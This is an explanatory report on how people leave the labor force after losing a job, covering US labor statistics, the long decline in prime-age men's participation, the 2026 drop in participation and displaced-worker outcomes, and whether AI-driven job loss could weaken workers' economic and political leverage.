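# Leaving the labor force after job loss, and whether AI could erode people's bargaining power this way

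## What it means to leave the labor force, and the argument in steps

The labor force consists of everyone who has a job or is actively looking for one. Many people who lose a job stay in the labor force because they start looking for another. Others never look, or give up after a few months, and then count as neither employed nor unemployed. Economists call this labor-force exit. Retirement and a return to full-time study are exits too, so researchers studying whether people are giving up on work usually focus on the prime-age population, those aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired. A related case is non-entry, in which a young person finishes education and never joins the labor force.

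If AI takes over much of the work that people do for pay, some of those who lose their jobs may leave the labor force for good. Some writers fear that people whom no employer needs will also have less influence over governments. That fear depends on several separate claims, and on how people are classified in labor statistics, which is easy to get wrong.

### Who counts as in and who counts as out

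The US figures come from the Current Population Survey, for which Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers ask a fixed series of questions about what each person did in one particular week, and the answers determine the person's status. Interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. The survey covers everyone aged 16 or over except members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. It has no upper age limit, so a retired ninety-year-old living at home counts as an adult outside the labor force.

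The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines employed people as those who, in the survey week, did at least one hour of paid work, did at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business, or were temporarily away from their job. Unemployed people had no job, could have started one, and made at least one active effort to find one in the previous four weeks. An effort is active if it could have led to a job offer by itself, such as applying for a job or calling an employer. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as unemployed even if they haven't searched. Everyone else is out of the labor force.

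Three ratios follow, each multiplied by 100 to give a percentage:

- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force
- participation rate = labor force ÷ adult population
- employment-to-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

The labor force definitions don't count taking a training course as an active search method, and they don't count a course that no employer sponsors as employment. A bookkeeper who loses her job, spends a year learning to be a nurse and applies for no jobs during that year is therefore out of the labor force, in the same category as a former colleague who has given up on work. If a study finds that more people leave the labor force after losing a job, a fair number of them may be retraining.

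### How exit hides job loss

Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 60 have jobs, 4 are unemployed and 36 are outside the labor force. Ten of the 60 then lose their jobs. The effect on the unemployment rate depends on whether those ten find new jobs, look for work or leave the labor force.

| | Before | All ten search | All ten stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Unemployed | 4 | 14 | 4 |
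| Outside the labor force | 36 | 36 | 46 |
| Unemployment rate | 4/64 = 6.3% | 14/64 = 21.9% | 4/54 = 7.4% |
| Participation rate | 64% | 64% | 54% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The town has lost a sixth of its jobs in both cases. If the ten people look for work, the unemployment rate more than triples. If they stop looking, it rises by about one point, and only because the labor force has shrunk. If just one of the four people who were already searching also gives up, the rate is 3/53, or 5.7%, which is lower than before anyone lost a job. The employment-to-population ratio falls by ten points whatever the ten decide, so it is a better guide to how many jobs have been lost, although it doesn't measure whether the people without jobs still want one.

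The Bureau publishes wider measures that include some of the people the unemployment rate leaves out. People are marginally attached to the labor force if they want a job, could start one, and have looked in the past 12 months (or since their last job, if it ended within that time) but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are marginally attached people who stopped looking because they think there is no work for them, they lack the schooling, or employers will find them too old. U-4 adds discouraged workers to both the numerator and the denominator of the unemployment rate, and U-5 adds all the marginally attached. Suppose the ten in the example searched for a month, stopped, and would still take a job. U-5 is then (4 + 10)/(54 + 10) = 14/64, or 21.9%, the same as if they had kept searching. But U-5 drops people once they have gone more than a year without searching, and it never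 includes those who haven't searched since the layoff.

These groups are small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported 105.0 million people outside the labor force in October 2026. About 6.0 million of them wanted a job, 1.6 million were marginally attached and 448,000 were discouraged. Including the marginally attached gives a U-5 rate of about 5.1%, compared with an official unemployment rate of 4.1%. The other 99 million have not necessarily all chosen freely not to work. Winship (2017) pointed out in *Declining Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* that since 1994 interviewers have not asked disabled people whether they want a job if they do not expect to return to work within six months. Nearly half of the prime-age men outside the labor force were in that position in 2014.

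The jobs report for November 2026 shows how unemployment can fall when the labor force shrinks, but it is poor evidence that people who had lost their jobs were giving up looking for work in large numbers. Payrolls fell by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The participation rate slipped to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, said that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, but added that the employment-to-population ratio had not changed, whereas in the town of 100 that ratio drops. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a one-month change in the household survey's employment count as statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000.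 Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thought that the labor force was probably not shrinking yet.

### Why a person stops looking

Economists explain the decision with the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will take a job. Savings, a partner's income, and benefits that end when work begins all raise it. Poor health raises it by making work harder, and so does anything that makes time at home more valuable, such as having a small child or a sick parent to care for. The reservation wage falls as savings run down, so a person who turned down a job in March may accept the same one in October.

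A wage above the reservation wage is not enough to keep someone searching, because the search itself costs money, time and a certain amount of humiliation. Let *w* be the monthly pay a person can expect, *R* the reservation wage, *T* the number of months the job would last, *p* the chance that a month of searching produces it, and *c* the cost of that month's search. Leaving aside refinements such as discounting, searching is worthwhile when

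*p* × (*w* − *R*) × *T* > *c*.

Suppose a man expects a job to pay $3,000 a month and last two years, and would accept as little as $2,600 a month. The job is worth $400 × 24 = $9,600 more to him than staying at home. If he has a 10% chance of finding it in a month, a month's search is worth $960, so he keeps looking if the search costs him $500. If the pay on offer falls to $2,700, a month's search is worth only $240, and he stops. He also stops if pay stays at $3,000 but his chance of an offer falls to 4%, because the search is then worth $384. In both cases, the pay on offer is still above his minimum, but he leaves the labor force because searching costs more than it is worth to him.

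The New York Fed asks Americans about two of these quantities. In July 2026 the average reservation wage for a new job reached $88,387 a year, the highest in the series. Respondents put their chance of getting at least one offer in the next four months at 18.0% on average, the lowest since March 2021. Both changes would tend to make people search less. But the averages alone are weak evidence about exit, because whether someone leaves the labor force depends on how their own reservation wage compares with the pay they could get.

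Mui and Schoefer (2025) made that comparison in *Reservation Raises* by asking people in representative US and German surveys what percentage change in pay would leave them indifferent between working and not working. Someone who earns $50,000 and would stop working below $45,000 is 10% away from that point. Many people were much closer. For small changes around current pay, the elasticity was above 3, meaning that a 1% change in wages alters the number of people who want to work by more than 3%. For large raises, the elasticity shrank toward 0.5. So a modest fall in pay could lead many people to leave the labor force, while even big raises would draw in comparatively few of those who are far from the point of indifference. These survey answers concern short-run changes, and people may behave differently when a pay cut is real and permanent.

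### Falling demand and free choice

A person can end up on the wrong side of the inequality in two ways. In demand-driven exit, the pay or the chance of an offer falls because employers want less of that person's labor. In chosen exit, the reservation wage rises while the jobs on offer stay the same, for example because benefits become more generous, a partner gets a better job, or work matters less to people than it used to. Chosen exit also includes people whose reservation wage has risen because of a health problem such as a bad back, although "chosen" is not quite the right word for them.

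Participation falls in both cases, but wages should move in opposite directions. If workers leave by choice, employers have to compete for those who remain, and pay rises. If employers want fewer workers, pay and participation fall together. Black, Furman and colleagues (2016) applied this test to American men in a VoxEU column summarizing a report by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The less-educated men whose participation had dropped most had also lost ground in pay, so they attributed most of the decline in participation to weaker demand for workers. Winship disagrees and thinks declining interest in work explains more.

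The test is sound in principle but imprecise, because both causes can operate at once, and because if the worst-paid workers leave first, the average wage of those who stay rises even when demand has collapsed. People also talk about the two causes in ways that blur them. Winship's example is a remark by the economist Alan Krueger that inactive men are not working because "it's not paying them enough to work". That could describe too little demand or too little supply, since pay can end up below the reservation wage either because pay fell or because the reservation wage rose.

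The distinction is essential when considering AI because only demand-driven exit can result from AI replacing workers. It also affects workers' influence, since their leaving causes a staff shortage only if employers still want them.

### The argument in six claims

The route from job loss to a loss of influence goes like this:

1. AI displaces workers, either because employers cut positions or because they stop filling them.
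2. Many of these workers leave the labor force instead of moving to other work.
3. Their exit lasts.
4. People outside the labor force lose economic leverage, the influence that comes from others needing one's work, taxes or cooperation.
5. Votes, wealth and organization do not make up for that loss.
6. Institutions then respond less to what people want or need.

Any one of these six steps can fail while the others hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%.

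The size and form of displacement are uncertain. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, but most of the workers whom firms dismissed found work again, so even substantial displacement need not lead to exit. Unemployment rose less when AI was even cheaper, because firms expanded, though the outcome depended on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The largest rise in unemployment, 9.2 points, came when AI cost as much as a person, and firms hired fewer people but dismissed no one. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is a reason to watch for people who never enter the labor force as well as those who leave it, since a hiring slump hits people who are looking for a first job.

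People who leave the labor force sometimes return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million unemployed Americans in October 2026, of whom 2.3 million were reentrants, people who had worked before, spent time outside the labor force, and were looking for work again. Many of them were probably parents or former students, so the figure does not show how often displaced workers return.

Workers' leverage depends less on exit from the labor force than the steps above suggest. The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labor think tank, argues that technology is not what has cut American workers' leverage in recent decades. It blames weaker unions, a federal minimum wage that has lost value, and a change in policymakers' priorities for the economy as a whole. If so, workers can lose leverage while they are still employed. AI might have the same effect. The concern in the National Academies'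 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is less a net loss of jobs than cheap machine substitutes eroding the value of what workers know. AI could therefore weaken workers' leverage even if hardly anyone left the labor force, and evidence against mass withdrawal would not rule this out.

The disagreement is clearest on politics. Jacobin's *Work, Well-Being, and the Prospect of Job Extinction* (2025) warns that workers could lose their power to resist if work disappears. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, discusses the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The paper replies that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true of the legal right to vote, but it is unclear whether votes would keep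 their force when voters' work and taxes matter less. It is also unclear how much governments ever responded to people because they needed them. Where officials act from law, habit or conviction, people's leverage could fall a long way before official decisions changed.

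## Prime-age participation: the long decline among men and the fall of 2026

Prime-age American men have been dropping out of the labor force since the 1950s, which provides decades of evidence on how withdrawal happens and whether it lasts. On average, 2.9% of them were outside the labor force in the 1950s. By 2023 the figure was 10.9%, according to *Pulled Out or Pushed Out?* (Bengali, Daly and colleagues, 2025). At the 1960 rate, about 5.0 million more men would have been in the labor force in 2023.

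Participation rose among prime-age women. Only about four in ten were in the labor force in the mid-1950s. *Good news and bad news about U.S. labor force participation* (Gould, Glynn and colleagues, 2025) puts their rate at 56.8% in 1976 and a record 77.9% in 2024. Over the same years, the men's rate fell from 94.1% to 89.3%. Because women gained more than men lost, the combined prime-age rate rose from 74.8% to 83.6%, so the men's decline isn't visible in the combined rate alone.

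The combined rate reached 84.0% in January 2026, close to the level that Scheid (2026), in *'Prime-age' Americans in workforce rise to 25-year high as jobs picture darkens*, called the highest in nearly 25 years. By September it was 83.7%, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). Berger noted that 80.7% of prime-age people had a job in November. If between 3% and 4% of the prime-age labor force was unemployed that month, participation was between 83.2% and 84.1%.

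Participation fell most steeply among men with little schooling. By 2023, about 16% of prime-age men with no more than a high school diploma were outside the labor force, compared with 6% of college graduates. Some of this gap reflects a change in who belongs to each group. Prime-age people with no education beyond high school fell from 29.8% of American adults in 1976–1984 to 16.8% in 2016–2024, according to *Trends in Labor Force Participation and Unemployment, 1976–2024* (Hornstein and Kudlyak, 2026). Many people who would once have stopped at high school now go further, and a larger share of those who still stop there would probably have struggled in any job market.

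Prime-age men's participation has fallen less in other rich countries. In Canada, their rate was between 91.5% and 92.0% from September 2025 to January 2026, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), two or three points above the American men's rate in 2024. The average prime-age rate for men and women together across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 83.9% in the third quarter of 2025, also according to FRED, so the United States looks ordinary on that measure. But Mexico and Turkey, where far fewer women work for pay, pull the OECD average down.

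### Newer generations of men start lower

To separate aging from other changes, Hornstein and Kudlyak sorted American adults into 44 groups by age, sex and education, and estimated a trend for each group. Their model treats a group's participation rate in a given year as a sum:

participation = cohort effect + age effect + business-cycle effect + measurement error.

Each group's trend is the sum of a cohort effect and an age effect, with booms and recessions taken out. The cohort effect stays with people born in a particular year for life, while the age effect applies to a stage of life, such as the late fifties, and can change gradually as retirement habits change. The national trend is the average of the 44 group trends, weighted by each group's share of the population.

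That national trend rose by about 4.1 points from 1976 to the mid-1990s and then fell by 4.4 points up to 2024. In the second period, aging alone lowered it by 4.3 points, and falling participation within groups lowered it by another 2.3. Rising education offset most of the difference between these combined losses and the net decline. The San Francisco Fed's *How Labor Force Participation Has Diverged Across Genders* (2026) shows that the trend looks quite different when men and women are considered separately.

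| Change in trend participation, 1976–2024 (percentage points, parts rounded) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Older population | −4 | −4 |
| More education | +3 | +6 |
| Change within groups of the same age and education | −9 | +6 |
| Total | −10.1 | +8.2 |

Cohort effects account for almost all of the decline within groups. A man born in 1985 was less likely to be in the labor force at 25 than a man born in 1955, and the gap tended to persist as he aged. Men under 25 account for about a third of the within-group decline. The participation rate of men aged 16 to 24 has dropped 11.5 percentage points since 2000, more than school enrollment can explain, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How Young Americans’ Declining Labor Force Participation Affects the Culture*.

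The cohort pattern looks more like men never entering the labor force, or being weakly attached to work from early on, than like mid-career layoffs driving the decline. If layoffs had driven it, each generation would have started out with about the same participation rate as its fathers' generation and fallen behind later.

This result comes partly from the model's assumptions, however. The model holds the age effect of the youngest group in each category constant, so any lasting change among men aged 25 to 34 has to count as a cohort effect. Hornstein and Kudlyak let the age effects of older men vary. Those effects would have risen if men who started with low participation had caught up in their forties, but on balance they didn't rise. Millennials are a partial exception. Bengali and colleagues found that an unusually large share of them were out of the labor force in their late twenties,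 many because they were still studying, and that the gap with the previous generation had mostly closed by their mid-thirties. A cohort effect can reflect anything that people born in the same year have in common, so a factory closing when they were 19 would produce one just as a change in attitudes would.

### Why men's participation fell

Weaker demand for less-educated men is the best-supported explanation, at least since 2000. Manufacturing employed 28.5% of working men in 1979 and 12.8% in 2024. Gould and colleagues cite Valletta and Barlow's estimate that the decline of routine manual jobs lowered prime-age participation by about 1.3 points between 2000 and 2017, slightly more than half of the total drop. States that lost more of these jobs tended to lose more participants, even after adjusting for other economic conditions. In their research review, *Explaining the Decline in the U.S.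 Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020), Abraham and Kearney also ranked weaker demand first, mainly because of import competition and industrial robots.

In *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men*, Binder and Bound (2019) accept that pay and participation fell together for this group, but argue that falling demand alone, with men's willingness to work unchanged, does not fit the data. They include changes in family structure in their explanation. A man with poor prospects is less likely to marry, and a man without a family to support has less reason to take an unpleasant job at $14 an hour, so a fall in demand can keep lowering participation after pay has stopped falling.

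Bengali and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Among men up to age 42 in their sample, 34% of baby boomers were unmarried, compared with 59% of millennials. Unmarried men were about 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to be out of the labor force than otherwise similar married men. Multiplying the 25-point rise in the unmarried share by that difference gives 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points of extra non-participation. That is probably an upper limit, since the millennials in the sample are younger on average and some of the men are single because they have no job.

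Levin and Vidart (2026) argue in *‘Nobody Wants to Work Anymore’* that men base their beliefs about whether work pays on the job market they have lived through. In the 2025 version of the paper, they linked individual work histories to wages in each man's state of birth. They found that prime-age men participated more if men's average wages there had been higher over their lifetime, even after controlling for current conditions. The effect persisted in men who had moved to another state, which makes their current local economy a less likely explanation. Childhood experience explained nearly all of the effect on participation, Fortune (2026) reported.

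If Levin and Vidart are right, the distinction between demand-driven and chosen exit does not hold over time, because a slump in one decade leads some men to choose not to work in the next, including some who were never laid off. Their account also implies that forecasts of a jobless future could do some damage even if they are wrong. Levin made this point about AI in Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026), saying that young men who keep reading that there will be no jobs may see little point in pursuing one.

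Prime-age men outside the labor force most often cite poor health as the reason. In *Where Have All the Workers Gone?*, Krueger (2017) found that nearly half of these men took pain medication daily, and that about two-thirds of those who did took a prescription drug. Participation had fallen further in counties where doctors prescribed more opioids. From this he estimated that the rise in prescriptions could account for up to 0.6 percentage points, or around a fifth, of the decline in prime-age men's participation between 1999 and 2015.

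The direction of causation is hard to establish. Men in pain may leave work, and men who have lost work may fall ill or take more drugs. Doctors also prescribe more painkillers in places where jobs wear people's bodies out. Krueger controlled for manufacturing employment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Men's participation had also been falling for decades before opioid prescriptions rose sharply in the late 1990s, so opioids can at most have worsened an existing decline.

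The political economist Nicholas Eberstadt puts much more weight on choice. In *Men Without Work* (2016), he describes a flight from work that has continued at a nearly constant pace since the mid-1960s, through booms and recessions, a pattern one would not expect if a shortage of jobs were the cause. He points to time diaries in which men outside the labor force report little housework, caregiving or volunteering, and about as many hours in front of screens as a full-time job would take. He thinks disability benefits and relatives' incomes make this life affordable.

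The diaries record what men do after they leave the labor force, and men who left because they couldn't find a decent job would also watch a lot of television. Eberstadt's point about timing is stronger, but he published it just after men's participation reached its low point. Participation then rose by 1.1 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, when jobs were plentiful. That gain is small compared with the earlier decline, but it shows that demand for labor still affects whether some of these men participate.

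Video games have received more attention than they deserve as a cause of prime-age exit. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) attributed about half of the increase in leisure among men aged 21 to 30 since 2004 to better games and recreational computing. But these improvements reduced the men's working hours by only a few percent, many of the men are under 25 and so not yet prime-age, and working fewer hours is not the same as leaving the labor force. Home computers were also rare before the 1980s, and the decline in participation was well under way by then.

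Some of the men counted as outside the labor force in the monthly survey are taking a short break between jobs. *The Rise of In-and-Outs* (Coglianese 2018) attributed between 20% and 40% of the decline in men's participation since 1977 to men who take such breaks and then return. The monthly survey can't distinguish them from men who will never work again. If every man took one month off every eight years, about 1% of men would be out of the labor force at any moment, even if none had left permanently. Coglianese traced most of the increase in these breaks to two household changes: more men have a partner with good earnings, and more young men live with their parents.

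Schooling and caregiving account for some of the rest. Bengali and colleagues found that both keep more men out of the labor force than they used to, and that a mismatch between men's skills and the available jobs matters at every age. They warn that their method can show associations but not causes. But schooling explains little about men over 40, and it is an odd explanation for men who never went beyond high school, the group with the highest rate of non-participation.

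Gould and colleagues note that men's participation fell less in comparable OECD countries than in the United States. Canada has also had video games, working wives and factory job losses, so something about the United States must have made the same pressures worse. Gould and colleagues suggest opioids and mass incarceration, since a criminal record makes a man harder to employ. They also point to the military, which employed the equivalent of 14% of prime-age men in 1967 and under 4% in the 2000s. Soldiers don't count in the civilian population, so a man who would once have been in uniform now lowers the participation rate if he can't find a civilian job. No one has added up all these causes without counting some twice.

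### Whether people come back

How much a wave of job losses harms workers' leverage depends partly on whether people who leave the labor force return. The Great Recession of 2007–2009 is the best test. *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan 2019) uses tax records to compare people by where they lived in 2007, even if they later moved. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in their 2007 local area between 2007 and 2009, people were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. Scaled up to the whole country, these lasting local effects account for over half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015. The effects were largest for older and lower-paid people.

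Tax records don't show whether a person without a job is still looking for one. But unemployment had returned to around 5% by 2015, so many of the missing workers must have been outside the labor force.

The prime-age participation rate began to recover in about 2015, after falling by 2.2 points in the six years after the 2008 recession began. Research from the mid-2010s often treated much of that loss as permanent. The rate fell abruptly in the pandemic, then rose from an average of 81.6% in 2021 to 83.6% in 2024, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2025). By then it was back at its 2001 level. Gould and colleagues compared periods of strong and weak demand since 1979. Men's participation rose by 0.1 points a year when unemployment averaged 4.7%, and fell by 0.2 points a year when unemployment averaged nearly 7%. Black men's participation, which had dropped furthest, rose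 substantially in the strong years and is now at its highest in nearly 25 years.

Both findings can be true because Yagan followed the same individuals over time, whereas the participation rate covers whoever is between 25 and 54 that year. A man laid off at 45 in 2009 turned 55 in 2019 and dropped out of the prime-age figures whether or not he ever worked again. By 2024 everyone who had been 40 to 54 in 2009, half of the prime-age range, had passed 54, and younger people who had not gone through the recession as workers had replaced them. So the prime-age rate can recover completely even if many of the people who lost their jobs never return to work.

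The recovery is evidence against the stronger claim that a large fall in employment permanently shrinks the labor force. But it took a decade of low unemployment, and women accounted for more of it than men. At the pace of 2014–2024, American men would need about another seventy years to return to their 1950s participation rate. The recovery also depended on employers wanting more workers again, and we can't tell from this history what would happen if they did not.

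### The fall of 2026

The participation rate for people aged 16 and over stayed between 62.4% and 62.7% from early 2023 to late 2025. It then fell by 0.9 points in six months, to 61.6% in June 2026, the lowest rate since 1976 outside the pandemic. In the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), the economist Alexander Bick used a shift-share decomposition to estimate how much of the drop came from changes in participation within age groups and how much came from changes in the population's age mix.

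The overall rate *P* is the sum over age groups of each group's population share *s* times its participation rate *p*. The change in *P* between two dates splits exactly into two parts:

Δ*P* = Σ *s* × Δ*p* + Σ (*p* − *P*) × Δ*s*,

where Δ means the change, and *s*, *p* and *P* without a Δ are averages of their values at the two dates. The first sum is the "behavior" part, which would be zero if every age group kept its old participation rate. The second is the composition part. It is negative when groups with below-average participation become a larger share of the population.

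For prime-age people, the behavior part is their average share times the change in their participation rate, or 0.476 × (−0.47) = −0.22 points. People aged 65 and over have a participation rate 43 points below average, and their share grew by 0.84 points, so their composition part is (18.9 − 62.0) × 0.0084 = −0.36 points. Repeating this for every group with Bick's figures gives the following.

| Age | Average share (%) | Change in share (points) | Average rate (%) | Change in rate (points) | Behavior (points) | Composition (points) |
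|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 14.4 | −0.05 | 55.3 | −0.27 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 25–54 | 47.6 | −0.55 | 83.5 | −0.47 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 55–64 | 14.8 | −0.25 | 66.5 | −0.68 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 65+ | 23.2 | +0.84 | 18.9 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.36 |
| Total | | | | | −0.33 | −0.49 |

The total is a fall of 0.82 points, slightly less than the published 0.9 because seasonally adjusted figures for age groups don't add up exactly to the adjusted figure for everyone. Changes in composition account for about three-fifths of the 0.82 points.

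Six months is too short for a population to age that much, and most of the composition part came from a correction to the data. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its household survey to new population estimates from the Census Bureau. In January 2026 this raised the share of people aged 65 and over by 0.62 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 in a usual month, and lowered the prime-age share by 0.51 points. The earlier figures had included too few older people, so this part of the decline doesn't reflect anyone leaving the labor force. Bick attributes 43% of the decline to the correction and 16% to ordinary aging, which leaves 41% for changes in behavior.

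The "behavior" component combines people who quit, people who couldn't find work and stopped looking, and people who never started, and the formula can't separate them. It can even include some aging, because participation among 55-to-64-year-olds falls when more of them are 63, even if no one has changed their plans. Employ America, a research group that favors full employment, used narrower age bands and attributed 0.55 points of a roughly 0.80-point decline between July 2025 and July 2026 to changes in population shares. Another 0.11 points came from lower participation among people over 65, few of whom are the displaced workers this argument is about.

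Almost all of the decline that Bick attributed to behavior came in June, when the prime-age rate fell by about 0.6 points. The rate had not moved that much in one month since January 1968, except in the first months of the pandemic. Bick considered this the one worrying number, but noted that the drop mostly undid a rise that had begun in late summer 2025, and that a single month of survey data is noisy. He proposed watching whether the rate stabilized or kept falling. It was 83.4% in July and August and 83.7% in September, so about two-thirds of the June drop had reversed within three months. This looks much more like noise or a brief dip than the start of a mass withdrawal.

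The number of Americans outside the labor force who said they wanted a job fell from 6.2 million in May to 5.9 million in July, according to Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data*. If many people had just given up looking, that number would probably have risen, because they would still want work for a while. Axios also cites the economist Jed Kolko, who found that participation among people over 55 had dropped because baby boomers were moving into the older part of that group, not because more were retiring early.

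The same January correction distorts the measured change in the size of the labor force. Rainey reported that the published figures show it shrinking by 1 million in the year to November 2026. Berger objects that this compares a corrected number with an uncorrected one, because the Bureau does not revise its earlier data. An experimental Bureau series that applies the correction to earlier data shows the labor force growing by 337,000. That is still much slower than the year before, when it grew by more than 1 million. New population estimates due within weeks could change the estimate again.

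Wage data so far do not support the view of Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, that employers now face a shortage of workers. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so average hourly pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

The effect of aging is even clearer over a longer period. Bick found that overall participation fell by 1.5 points between June 2019 and June 2026, and that the changing mix of ages alone would have lowered it by 1.7 points. On average, then, people of a given age were slightly more likely to be in the labor force in 2026 than people of the same age were in 2019.

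## What displaced workers do next: new jobs, retraining or withdrawal

The Current Population Survey's Displaced Worker Supplement comes closer than national participation rates to showing how many people give up on work after losing a job, because those rates also cover people who never lost one. Every second January, interviewers ask people aged 20 and over whether, in the previous three calendar years, they lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that about 7.4 million people lost jobs for these reasons between 2023 and 2025, 1.2 million more than in the previous survey. In January 2026, 67.6% of them had a job again, 19.3% were unemployed and 13.1% were outside the labor force.

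Most of the detailed results concern the 3.3 million "long-tenured" displaced workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years. In 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were outside the labor force. The share back at work is about the same as it was two decades ago, although it fell to about 49% in January 2010, after the Great Recession. It was 64.8% in January 2004, according to the table *Displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, and 65.7% in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024). In January 2022, more long-tenured displaced workers were outside the labor force (22.3%) than unemployed (12.4%), but by 2026 more were looking for work than had stopped.

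The chance of withdrawal depends heavily on age.

| Long-tenured displaced workers | Working again, Jan. 2026 (%) | Working again, Jan. 2024 (%) | Unemployed, Jan. 2024 (%) | Outside the labor force, Jan. 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| 55–64 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 16.1 | 28.6 |
| 65 and over | 38.6 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 52.5 |

About one in eleven displaced prime-age workers (8.8%) in the 2024 survey had left the labor force, while about one in six of all prime-age Americans were outside it that year. The rate was lower for the displaced workers because they had spent at least three years with one employer and were strongly attached to work to begin with. A fair comparison would be with similar people who kept their jobs, but the survey has no such group. Some of the 8.8% would have left anyway, for instance to look after a child, and many of the over-65s would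 have retired.

Research with a comparison group also finds that the lasting damage falls on older workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Gathmann and colleagues in which workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed four years after a mass layoff. Employment among workers under 50 had fallen very little, because more of them moved elsewhere.

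The aging of the workforce also makes withdrawal look more common than it used to be. People aged 55 and over made up 21% of long-tenured displaced workers in January 2004 and 37% in January 2024. Over the same period, the share of these displaced workers who were outside the labor force rose from 15.0% to 18.2%, but among those of prime age it fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. If the age mix had stayed as it was in 2004, the overall share in 2024 would have been about 13.5%.

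The Bureau's tables don't sort these workers by education. Occupation is a rough substitute, and reemployment rates differ surprisingly little by occupation. In January 2026, 65.3% of those who had lost managerial and professional jobs were working again, the same share as for production and transportation workers. The highest rate was 69.2%, among those who had lost sales and office jobs, and the Bureau considers the differences too small to be meaningful.

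### What the survey misses

The supplement covers only employees, so a freelance translator who loses their clients doesn't count as displaced, and neither does anyone whose business failed. It also leaves out people who never got a first job because employers had stopped hiring, which is a serious gap if AI reduces employment mainly by leaving positions unfilled.

Each person's status was recorded once, anywhere from a few weeks to three years after the job ended. Someone who lost a job in December 2025 had barely begun to search by January, while someone who lost one in early 2023 might have left the labor force and come back. Some of the 15.7% outside the labor force are retraining full-time, so the share who have given up is smaller than that.

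The figures for small groups are unreliable. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share outside the labor force was 36.6% in January 2024 and 19.6% two years later. The first figure is probably based on fewer than 200 interviews, because each of the 60,000 households in the survey represents more than 2,000 others. The drop is therefore weak evidence that older men have become less likely to retire after layoffs.

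### Lower pay and the decision to stop looking

Many of those who find work again earn less than before. In January 2026, about 49% of people who had lost one full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. In *Employment, Hours, and Earnings Consequences of Job Loss*, Farber (2017) used three decades of data from the same survey and found that the average drop in weekly earnings for this group was fairly small, and that a substantial minority earned more.

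Studies that follow workers through tax and payroll records find much larger losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan examined Pennsylvania workers with at least six years in their jobs who left firms that were cutting staff. Several years later, they were still earning about 25% less than if they had kept those jobs.

The two results are compatible. Farber's comparison excludes anyone still out of work or working only part-time. It also compares workers' new pay with their old pay, whereas Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan compared displaced workers with similar people who stayed employed and whose pay kept rising. Suppose a woman loses a $50,000 job and five years later earns $50,000 again, while her former colleagues now earn $58,000. Farber's measure would show no loss, although she earns about 14% less than her former colleagues. Jacobson,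 LaLonde and Sullivan also found that earnings begin to fall before the layoff, as a failing firm cuts hours, so the last paycheck can be a misleadingly low benchmark.

Davis and von Wachter estimated the total of these earnings losses in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), using Social Security records for men with at least three years in their jobs. Over the twenty years after a mass layoff, with future losses discounted at 5% a year, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For a man earning $60,000, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000 respectively.

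Studies disagree on whether education protects displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre cite one in which college graduates' wages fell by 20% after displacement and high school dropouts' by 3%, perhaps because graduates had more firm-specific training to lose. They also cite a Swedish study in which better-educated workers lost less. The next job seems to make a large difference. Neffke and colleagues found that people who moved into more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would have earned if they had not been displaced, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never did.

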